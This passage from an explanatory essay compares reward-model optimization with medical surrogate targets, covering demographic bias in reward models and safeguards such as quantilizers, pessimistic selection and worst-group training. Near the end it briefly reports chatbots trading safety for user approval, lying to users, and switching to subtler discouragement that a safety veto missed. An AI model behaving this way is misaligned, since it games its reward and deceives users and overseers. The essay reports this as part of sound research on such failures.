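These figures combine a constant advantage for the white or male prompt, $c$, with a bonus, $b$, that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. For race,

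$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.24$ and $b \approx 0.09$. For gender, $c$ is about 0.23 and $b$ about 0.15.

GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so it removes the constant, even though this score gap is the larger part and looks more objectionable. The bonus remains because it applies to only some of those answers. Suppose two answers would tie if the reward model ignored race. With the bonus, the answer written for a white user leads by 0.09 under the white prompt, and the other answer leads by 0.09 under the black prompt. Training therefore rewards the language model for answering the two users differently, although the researchers had chosen prompts for which it should not.

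The push is small in any one comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward lead of 0.09 corresponds to a 52% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.15 to 54%. But training applies the push in the same direction on thousands of answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen language model on 10,000 conversations that never referred to people, so that it would start out treating groups alike. Next, they trained it for 1,000 steps using ordinary GRPO with the Skywork reward model. They compared answers written for each of two groups by swapping any race or gender terms and scoring the answers under the same prompt. Before the GRPO training, the answers scored about equally well. Afterward, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt.

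Reward rose on prompts that didn't mention any group, so by the usual measure the training had worked. But three language models acting as judges rated the trained model as less consistent between the two groups in its advice, tone and assumptions about the user's ability. The trained model also made more unprompted remarks about race and gender.

This is good evidence that optimization can turn small differences in reward into visible differences in treatment. The researchers didn't repeat the training with a reward model that lacked the bonus, so it is uncertain how much of the change the bonus caused. They also tested only one reward model and one small language model, and they used another model to determine which prompts should get identical answers. The main results combine both prompts in each pair, so they indicate that the model treated the groups less alike, but not that either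 group would have been better off without the training.

### When the group is in the picture

A constant bonus can change which answer scores highest if only some of the answers to a prompt get it. Suppose an image generator makes two equally good pictures, one of a White doctor and one of a Black doctor, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any picture of a White person. If the scores also contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the picture of the White doctor scores higher 64% of the time.

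In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in reward models for images, using sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the accompanying text described the person as dishonest.

To raise the reward, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which three image generators make pictures, without changing the generators themselves. The starting pictures showed people of a known race and gender at work, while the prompts named only an occupation and what the person was doing. After optimization with HPS, an automated classifier labeled the person White in 89.2% of the pictures that had shown non-White people. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, a model that scores how well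 a picture fits its prompt. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed White.

The reward models seem to have caused much of the shift. Instability in the starting pictures could also have contributed, because the researchers had to search for noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned neither race nor gender. Almost any change to that noise might have returned the generator to its usual output. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward instead, pictures of non-White people mostly remained non-White.

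In a separate test, the prompts specified a person's gender, often their race, and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza or holding a smartphone. Optimizing for PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The share rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

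Here an optimization gap is visible in the pictures themselves, and an unrequested sexualized picture is bad whatever its score. The exact percentages are less reliable because the starting pictures covered only 15 occupations and the researchers classified race by comparing each picture with photographs of real people, using a version of CLIP, which was also one of the reward models under test. Adjusting noise can also reach pictures that the generator would rarely produce otherwise, so choosing the best of a few ordinary samples might have much weaker effects. As with BBQ, the people affected are those depicted, who may not be the users.

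### Telling the model who the user is

In the survey experiments, Elle tested whether reward models rank answers better for a group when told that the user belongs to it. Elle gave them this information in three ways: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the user's background with its answer. The effects were small, and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the information.

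A small average effect can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 language models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. It instructed the models to take a group's perspective in some tests but not others, and scored how similar their ratings were to those of people from different groups on a scale from 0 to 1.

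Without the instruction, the judges generally matched White and college-educated people best. This differs from Elle's result for reward models on survey questions, so which group a model matches best probably depends on the task. Adding a profile made almost no difference on average for judges trained to follow instructions, but it moved them slightly closer to White people and to men, and further from Black people, Asian people and women.

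The largest losses were on offensive comments. Asking a judge to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black people's ratings by 0.074, equivalent to about 0.3 of a step on the five-point scale. For women, the loss was 0.035. Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the profile made the judges rate them as noticeably more offensive. The judges seem to have relied on a stereotype of who takes offence. When earlier versions of the same models, without instruction training, were given a profile, their ratings moved closer to those of every group.

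The study drew on 43,402 ratings by 971 people, but each text had only about six ratings, so the views of Black people on a particular text might come from one or two individuals. Averaging over thousands of texts makes the overall pattern more reliable, and the researchers confirmed it with a second measure that was less sensitive to how widely ratings were spread. They used the models only as judges and did not train another model on the models' ratings.

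Adapting to each person's past ratings instead of their demographics can also leave some people worse off. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, used PRISM ratings to estimate how sensitive each user was to insults, threats and other kinds of toxic language. They tried seven ways of adjusting a chatbot's answers to these sensitivities, and measured how far each answer's toxicity scores were from those of the answer the user had liked best.

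On average, all seven methods brought the answers closer, by 28 to 47%. One method had another model rewrite the user's prompt to suit their sensitivities. It reduced the average distance by 28% but increased it for mixed-race users. The increase could be due to chance, because the test covered only 200 prompts and the groups were of unequal size. Repeating each method three times reduced the effect of randomness in the chatbot's answers but did not add any users. An automatic classifier produced the toxicity scores, and it can misjudge dialects and references to identity. The sensitivity estimates also depended on how toxic the answers shown to each user were, so someone who happened to see more insults could look more sensitive to them.

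### From reward error to harm

None of these studies traces an error in the reward model through to a worse outcome for a group of users. Mire and colleagues measured ranking errors but did not optimize anything. The Meta researchers traced a bias in the reward model through training to changed behavior, but used other models to judge the answers. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the most striking changes after optimization, but those changes were to pictures, and they did not study how the pictures affected anyone.

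The missing test is whether members of a group rate the answer a reward model selects for them above or below the answer they would otherwise have received. PRISM contains most of the necessary data, because its participants reported their backgrounds and rated several answers to their own prompts from 0 to 100. A researcher could have a reward model choose among the answers to each prompt, then compare the participant's rating of the chosen answer with their average rating of all the answers. If a group tended to rate the chosen answers below that average, selection would be harming the group by its members' own standards.

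Small groups would be the hardest to assess. Distinguishing an accuracy of 45% from guessing (50%) takes at least 400 independent pairs of answers, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and more if many pairs come from the same person. The ratings would also measure immediate approval rather than lasting benefit, and selection could still harm some members of a group even if its average looked good.

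## Safeguards for individuals, prompts and groups

A safeguard against one of these failures may do nothing about another. Limiting the dose can protect a patient who doesn't respond to a drug, but limiting the number of answers a developer samples does little when the reward model ranks a prompt's answers backwards.

| Failure | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|
| Doctors keep raising the dose for patients who do not respond | The lowest sufficient dose, a search for the cause, a rule for stopping |
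| One target helps some patients and harms others | Individual targets |
| Selection finds answers that the reward model overrates | A penalty for unfamiliar answers, or a random choice among the better ones |
| A reward model serves some groups badly | Training for the worst-served group |
| A surrogate points to the wrong people to treat | Comparison with random assignment, worst-case analysis |
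| A model fitted to one user learns harmful answers | A safety limit shared by all users |

### The lowest sufficient dose

*Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia* (Aapro, Gascón and colleagues, 2019) traces how US advice on anaemia drugs changed after the trials. In 2007, after CHOIR and CREATE, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had manufacturers add a boxed warning that doctors should keep kidney patients' haemoglobin between 10 and 12 g/dL. In 2011, the FDA removed this range and recommended the lowest dose that reduces the need for transfusions.

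The difference matters most for non-responders. A patient who stays at 9.5 g/dL on a large dose is still below the old range, which gave the doctor a reason to prescribe more. Under the 2011 advice, a larger dose makes sense only if it is likely to spare the patient a transfusion. Doctors still measure haemoglobin, but they no longer have to raise it to a particular value.

There is little evidence on whether the change helped patients. Prescribing had already fallen before it. Aapro and colleagues report that in US hospital records covering 86,763 patients, use of the drugs for kidney disease and chronic anaemia fell by a third between January 2005 and June 2011, with the largest drop in 2009. Any later fall in strokes could therefore have several causes. The best argument for lower doses is still the harm in the original trials.

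Lower doses also have a drawback. In TREAT, patients on placebo needed more transfusions than those on darbepoetin. Transfusions are a particular problem for people waiting for a kidney transplant, because transfused blood can cause the immune system to produce antibodies against a donor's tissue.

The current international guideline, from the organization Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), combines the lowest possible dose with a numerical target. Babitt, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline*, recommend keeping haemoglobin at or below 11.5 g/dL in adults on these drugs, and typically at or above 10. They advise doctors to cut the dose by 25 to 50% if haemoglobin rises by more than about 1 g/dL in two weeks, and to consider suspending the drug after a stroke or a serious blood clot.

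When to start treatment depends on the patient. For people on dialysis, the guideline suggests starting at a haemoglobin of 9 to 10 g/dL or below. Someone who has recently had a stroke may prefer to wait until it is near 9 or lower, while a transplant candidate may want to start closer to 10. The ceiling and the limit on rapid rises mainly protect patients who respond well, so someone whose haemoglobin never reaches 10 needs a different rule.

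### Patients who do not respond

Under the KDIGO definition, patients respond poorly if they miss the target despite a significant increase in dose, or need high doses to stay at it. The definition gives no figure for a high dose. In the UK, *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* (Mikhail, Brown and colleagues, 2017) puts it at more than 300 units of epoetin per kilogram a week when injected under the skin.

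For a patient who weighs 70 kg, that is 21,000 units a week. The maximum dose in CHOIR was 20,000, and McCullough and colleagues found a higher risk above about 10,000. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Portolés, Martín and colleagues, 2021) describes a Swedish registry in which doses above 88 units per kilogram, or about 6,200 for the same patient, were associated with more major cardiovascular events. Sicker patients need higher doses, so none of these associations establishes a safe limit. But if high doses are harmful, the UK threshold identifies non-responders too late to prevent much of the harm.

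Both guidelines advise doctors to look for the cause of a poor response, such as iron deficiency, inflammation or hidden bleeding. Portolés and colleagues explain that more of the drug may not help because inflammation raises levels of hepcidin, a hormone that traps iron inside storage cells, and can also damage the cells that develop into red blood cells. A larger dose of epoetin stimulates the bone marrow to make more blood without supplying the iron it needs.

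The best evidence for treating the cause comes from PIVOTAL, a randomized trial in haemodialysis patients who were taking anaemia drugs. One group received 400 mg of intravenous iron a month unless blood tests showed they already had plenty. The other received iron only when the tests showed a shortage. Babitt and colleagues report that the first group had moderately fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events, and needed fewer transfusions and lower doses of the anaemia drugs. The benefit could have come from the iron, the lower doses of anaemia drugs or both. The trial did not select patients for poor response, so it supports the general strategy more than a rule specific to non-responders. A US work group endorsed this use of iron in *KDOQI US Commentary on KDIGO 2026 Anemia Guideline* (2026).

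If a patient still responds poorly, doctors can try a HIF-PHI, a newer kind of pill that prompts the body to make its own erythropoietin. Under the KDIGO guideline, doctors should end the treatment after three to four months if the patient isn't producing enough red blood cells. Babitt and colleagues warn that nobody has established the safety or benefit of these pills for poor responders. The few studies in such patients did not meaningfully examine clinical outcomes beyond haemoglobin, so a doctor who switches drugs may again be improving the proxy without knowing whether the patient benefits.

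Stopping treatment for patients who don't respond could be much better than continuing it. In the invented dose example, treating everyone to a fixed target lowers average risk by 0.25 points. Withholding the drug from the non-responders, a quarter of the patients, lowers it by 0.75 points and harms nobody. But these figures assume that non-responders get the full side effects of each dose, which no trial has confirmed.

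### Individual blood sugar goals

The American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines keep a general HbA1c goal below 7% and advise doctors to adjust it to the patient. According to *Progress in research on the association between glucose metabolism disorders*, current guidelines allow stricter goals for younger patients who have not had diabetes for long and have no severe complications. They relax the goal for older patients and those with long-standing diabetes, several other illnesses or a history of severe hypoglycaemia.

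Organizations disagree about how far to relax the HbA1c goal for frail older people. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* compares their goals. The American Geriatrics Society suggests below 8%, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommend 8 to 9%, and Diabetes Canada recommends 7.1 to 8.5%. A goal with a lower limit gives more protection. A frail patient with an HbA1c of 6.4% meets the "below 8%" goal but falls below the Canadian range, so the doctor has a reason to reduce treatment.

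HbA1c reflects average blood glucose and can hide dangerous lows, so doctors can also set limits on the time a patient spends with low glucose. *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a health bulletin for US clinicians, sets these limits at less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. It also recommends drugs with proven heart and kidney benefits for patients at high risk, whatever their HbA1c, so the choice of drug depends on its effect on outcomes.

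*Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* (Orsi, Bonora and colleagues, 2020) examined whether individual goals separate safe from dangerous blood sugar levels in 15,773 Italian patients, followed for an average of 7.4 years. Each patient's HbA1c goal started at below 6.5%, and the researchers raised it by half a percentage point for each of four risks: age over 70, diabetes for more than ten years, advanced complications, and another severe illness. A 75-year-old who had had diabetes for 12 years and a previous heart attack got a goal of below 8%. An HbA1c of 7.2%, slightly above the usual goal, would count as too low for this patient.

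In the raw figures, people well below their goals died at the highest rate, largely because older and sicker patients had the highest goals and were the most likely to fall below them. After adjustment for these differences, the hazard of death was 42% higher for people well above their goals than for people close to their goals. Being well below the goal raised the hazard only among patients taking insulin or other drugs that can cause hypoglycaemia, by 10% (confidence interval 1 to 22%).

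This pattern fits the idea that the treatment, rather than the low HbA1c itself, causes the harm. But patients on insulin tend to have more advanced disease, and adjustment may not have fully removed this difference. The researchers also assigned the individual goals afterwards. When the patients joined the study, the recommended goal was below 7% for everyone. The study therefore supports considering age and illness when judging a patient's HbA1c, but it did not test whether aiming for individual goals saves lives.

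### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

When a developer samples hundreds of answers, some will be unlike anything the reward model learned to judge, and a few of those may get very high scores by mistake. *Pessimistic* selection lowers the scores of such answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this as follows:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model to a set of prompts. Nobody needs to label them as right or wrong.
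2. Run the answers through the reward model and record the numbers it computes internally at one of its layers.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers.
4. For each new answer $y$ to prompt $x$, measure the predictor's squared error, $\alpha(x,y)$, and select the answer with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

The predictor was trained only on ordinary answers, so it makes larger errors on unusual ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

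The researchers trained a predictor on answers to GSM8K maths problems and tested it on three sets of problems, with up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Problems | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
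| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than made up for the loss from over-optimizing the reward model. On the two harder sets, it limited the damage from a bad reward model, but the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar answer.

The penalty may have helped partly by selecting answers that gave the final result in the required format, which made them easier to mark. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, which familiar answers tend to follow.

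The penalty takes roughly as much compute as the reward. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's numbers more accurately, but their selections at $n = 512$ were correct less often (78 to 80% of the time, compared with 81 to 82% for smaller predictors). A predictor that reproduces everything well no longer picks out the unusual answers.

The method may protect unusual prompts least. If a prompt is so unfamiliar that all its answers get the same large penalty, the penalty doesn't change which answer scores highest. If most answers are based on the same misreading of the question and only a few are based on the correct reading, the penalty could favor the misreading because it is more common.

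### Choosing at random from the top fraction

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016, which limits optimization pressure directly. It ranks ordinary actions by their score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the highest. With $q = 0.1$, a developer would sample many answers, keep the best-scoring tenth and return one of them at random.

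Answers in the top tenth become ten times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. No answer's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of $1/q$. If $C$ is any kind of harm, measured so that it is never negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{ordinary}}[C].$$

If one in 1,000 ordinary answers to a prompt would seriously mislead the user, the quantilizer will return such an answer at most 1% of the time. This limit holds however bad the reward model is. It applies to each prompt separately, not just to the average across prompts, which could look good even if a minority of prompts did badly.

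Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely to be returned. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst case as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, but the quantilizer's choice ranks higher on average, at the 95th percentile of scores compared with the 91st.

The quantilizer and best-of-n differ mainly in how they behave when the developer samples more answers. With 1,000 answers, the quantilizer still picks from the best 100, while best-of-n takes the highest-scoring one. If the reward model is badly wrong about the top 0.1% of answers, the quantilizer returns one of them about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

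The same bound also limits the benefits. If only one answer in 1,000 solves a hard problem, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can return a solution at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. The bound also provides no protection when ordinary answers are often harmful. If 20% of them are, the limit is ten times that, or 200%.

A quantilizer also does little to help when the reward model consistently ranks a prompt's answers backwards. In the invented mixture of prompts, random answers have an average quality of 0.50, but the quantilizer's answers to the reversed minority average 0.05. A quantilizer protects against rare disasters, and only a better ranking would help these prompts.

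A more recent method by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) also restricts how far the selected answers as a whole can move from the language model's ordinary ones. This limit applies to all unusual answers, including good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that the method's results did not get worse as $n$ grew, but that with most models it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n at a well-chosen $n$.

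### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, a method from 2024, deals with groups that want different things. It uses a separate reward model, $r_g$, for each group $g$, and trains the language model $\pi$ to make the lowest group average as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; E_\pi\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a developer can choose between two language models, and the majority makes up 90% of users.

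| Language model | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.695 |

Ordinary training selects A, and training for the worst-served group selects B. Under B, the minority gains 0.25 and the average falls by 0.065. Whether B is the better choice depends partly on how serious the minority's losses are under A. It may be worth giving nine people slightly less stylish answers to spare a tenth person dangerous advice, but not to spare that person a slightly dull answer.

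The choice also depends on comparing scores from different reward models. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 1 to all the minority's scores wouldn't change the preferences they predict. But it would make the majority appear worse served, and the method would choose A. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model solves this problem but doesn't establish that a one-point gain means as much to one group as to the other.

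Optimization can distort the comparison further. A small group supplies less data, so its reward model may overrate more answers. Training can then raise the group's score without giving its members better answers. Once that score is no longer the lowest, the method stops protecting them.

Another 2024 method, *group robust preference optimization*, avoids comparing reward scores. (Its initials are also GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm.) It trains the language model directly on people's choices and gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts poorly:

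$$\min_\pi \; \max_{w} \; \sum_g w_g L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g$ is the average prediction loss for group $g$, and the weights $w_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1.

A high loss can mean that the model serves a group badly, or that the group's choices are inconsistent. The best possible loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a group whose members choose at random, and 0.33 for a group that agrees on 90% of choices. The method would put most of its weight on the random choosers, even though further training could not help them. Comparing each group's loss with its lowest achievable loss would be fairer, but a developer would have to estimate that minimum.

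Cai and colleagues apply a similar idea to single users by giving more weight to those whose choices are hard to predict. With little data per person, chance largely affects who appears hard to predict, so the extra weight could partly fit the reward model to noise.

### Using a surrogate to decide whom to treat

Group training still uses averages, but a doctor must decide whether to treat a particular patient, often before the outcome is known. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* that relying on a surrogate can lead to bad treatment decisions even if the treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome for everyone.

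Suppose patients differ in a trait $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treatment improves the surrogate by $2 + x$ and the outcome by $2 - x$. If there is enough of the drug for everyone, doctors who follow the surrogate will correctly treat all the patients. If there is enough for only half, they will treat the patients with the highest $x$, who benefit least.

| Who gets the drug | Average benefit per treated patient | Average benefit over the whole population |
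|---|---|---|
| Those who gain most on the outcome | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| A random half | 1.50 | 0.750 |
| Those who gain most on the surrogate | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Nobody | None | 0 |

Xu and colleagues propose three measures of a surrogate's value for such decisions. *Surrogate regret* is the loss compared with the best rule, here $0.875 - 0.625 = 0.25$. *Surrogate gain* is the benefit compared with treating nobody, here 0.625. *Surrogate efficiency* is the benefit compared with random assignment, here −0.125, so random assignment would be better. A comparison only with treating nobody would not reveal this.

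The measures can be estimated from two separate datasets, one with the surrogate and one with the outcome. In a large online advertising dataset, Xu and colleagues used visits to an advertiser's site and exposure to the advertisement as surrogates for conversions, which are what advertisers pay for. Both surrogates did much better than random assignment. A developer with limited computing power could make the same comparison with random assignment before drawing extra samples for the prompts where reward rises most.

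All three measures are population averages, so a rule with low regret can still harm some people. Liu and colleagues, in their work on surrogate markers, instead look for a use of the surrogate that holds up under the least favorable explanation of a trial's results. In the simplest version, they predict a treatment's effect on one person's outcome by multiplying its effect on that person's surrogate by a number $\beta$. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the average squared error by

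$$R = 2\beta c - \beta^2 g.$$

Here $c$ is the average product of the two effects on each person, and $g$ is the average squared effect on the surrogate. A trial can only narrow the range of these values, so Liu and colleagues choose the $\beta$ with the best worst-case result over that range.

Let $g = 1$ for simplicity. If $c$ could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, every nonzero $\beta$ makes predictions worse for some possible values of $c$, so the safest choice is to ignore the surrogate. If $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, the safest choice is $\beta = 0.2$, which reduces the error by at least 0.04. But if $c$ is really 0.5, this choice reduces the error by only 0.16, while $\beta = 0.5$ would reduce it by 0.25. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off between safety and accurate prediction in simulations.

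Their guarantee does not rule out harm to some individuals. If the product of the two effects is 1 for 90% of people and −1 for the other 10%, $c$ is 0.8 and the surrogate looks very useful, even though it points in the wrong direction for one person in ten. Protecting those people requires information that distinguishes them from the rest.

### A safety limit for personal reward models

A reward model fitted to one user can learn to favor answers that harm them. One proposed safeguard is to let the personal model choose only among answers that a shared safety model accepts:

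$$\max_y \; r_u(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,y) \ge c,$$

where $r_u$ is the user's own reward model, $s$ is the shared safety score and $c$ is the minimum acceptable score.

Setting a minimum safety score is stricter than adding the two scores together. If the developer maximizes $r_u + s$, an answer that scores 5 points higher on pleasing the user can win despite scoring 2 points lower on safety. In Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta, safety scores fell as the model learned to earn heart reactions, even though safety was still part of the reward. A fixed minimum would have prevented that tradeoff from pushing safety below the chosen level.

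However, selecting the answer that the personal model ranks highest may favor the safety model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of candidate answers are harmful but very appealing to the user, and the safety model blocks 90% of those. One candidate in 1,000 is then harmful and gets past it. If the personal model always ranks such an answer first, best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. A developer should therefore test the safety model on answers that the personal model has selected, because the error rate on ordinary answers will be misleadingly low. In Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, vetoing harmful conversations similarly led the chatbot to switch from lying to subtler discouragement, which the veto often missed.

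A shared safety model also needs information about the user, because the same reassurance can be safe for one student and dangerous for another. But a user profile can introduce stereotypes as well as context, as seems to have happened with the judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests.

Restricting the personal model itself is another option. Cai and colleagues build each user's reward from a small set of shared functions:

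$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to the user. The model can't learn a new preference from three unusual choices, which should reduce overfitting. But if one of the shared functions rewards agreement, a user who likes flattery can still end up with a large weight on it. The designers intended the restriction to improve predictions, not to serve as a safety limit.

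### Estimating one person's response

The main objection to individual safeguards is that they depend on knowing how each person will respond, and such estimates are noisy. In the dose example, suppose a doctor tests patients first and withholds treatment from those who appear not to respond. If the test misclassifies a share $e$ of both responders and non-responders, and non-responders make up a share $p$ of patients, the average change in risk is

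$$-(1-p)(1-e) + 2pe.$$

With 25% non-responders, this is better than treating everyone as long as the error rate $e$ is below 40%, so even a rather poor test helps. At an error rate of 20%, average risk falls by 0.50 points, twice as much as when everyone is treated, but a fifth of the non-responders still get the harmful treatment and a fifth of the responders miss out.

The test has to be much more accurate when the people at risk are rare. Setting the formula equal to the result of treating everyone gives a maximum useful error rate of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of patients who are non-responders. This maximum is 9.5% if 5% of patients are non-responders and 3.9% if 2% are. Above it, the benefit lost by wrongly excluded responders outweighs the harm avoided. The calculation treats all points of risk equally, so someone who cared more about avoiding harm than about missing a benefit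 would accept a less accurate test.

For personal reward models, a developer can reduce the noise by starting from the average user and moving toward the individual as evidence accumulates. Suppose that users prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation between users of 10 percentage points. After $m$ choices, a standard estimate of one user's rate is

$$\hat p = 0.6 + \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.24/m}\,(\bar p - 0.6),$$

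where $\bar p$ is the share of short answers among that user's choices, 0.01 is the variance between users, and 0.24 is the approximate variance of a single choice. If a new user picks the longer answer three times out of three, the estimate falls only to 53%, so the model still leans toward short answers. A typical user is now protected from an unlucky start.

That protection makes the model slower to adapt to a user with unusual tastes. Someone who prefers short answers only 40% of the time would need to make about 24 choices before the estimate could be expected to reach 50%. Until then, the model would tend to give them answers of the wrong length. The delay could be serious if the difference concerned safety rather than length.

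A second part of the objection is that optimization can corrupt the estimate. A chatbot influences the conversations from which developers infer a user's preferences, whereas a drug does not select the blood tests a doctor sees. After months of flattery, a user may rate flattery more highly or stop expecting criticism. If the developer then fits an individual limit to those ratings, the limit will allow more of the flattery it was meant to restrict.

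Measuring the response before adapting the model would help, much as TREAT's investigators classified patients before the long series of dose adjustments. A developer could also keep answering a small random share of each user's prompts with an unadapted model, and check whether the adapted answers are still better by a measure other than approval.

That check needs a lot of data from each user. Estimating the success rate of the unadapted answers to within a standard error of 10 percentage points takes up to 25 results. If 5% of answers come from the unadapted model, a user who gets 20 answers a day gets one of these a day, so 25 days would be enough if every answer produced a result. If the user gave feedback on only one answer in 1,000, it would take about 68 years. Developers would have to pool results from similar users, and could then miss harm to a user who differs from the others.
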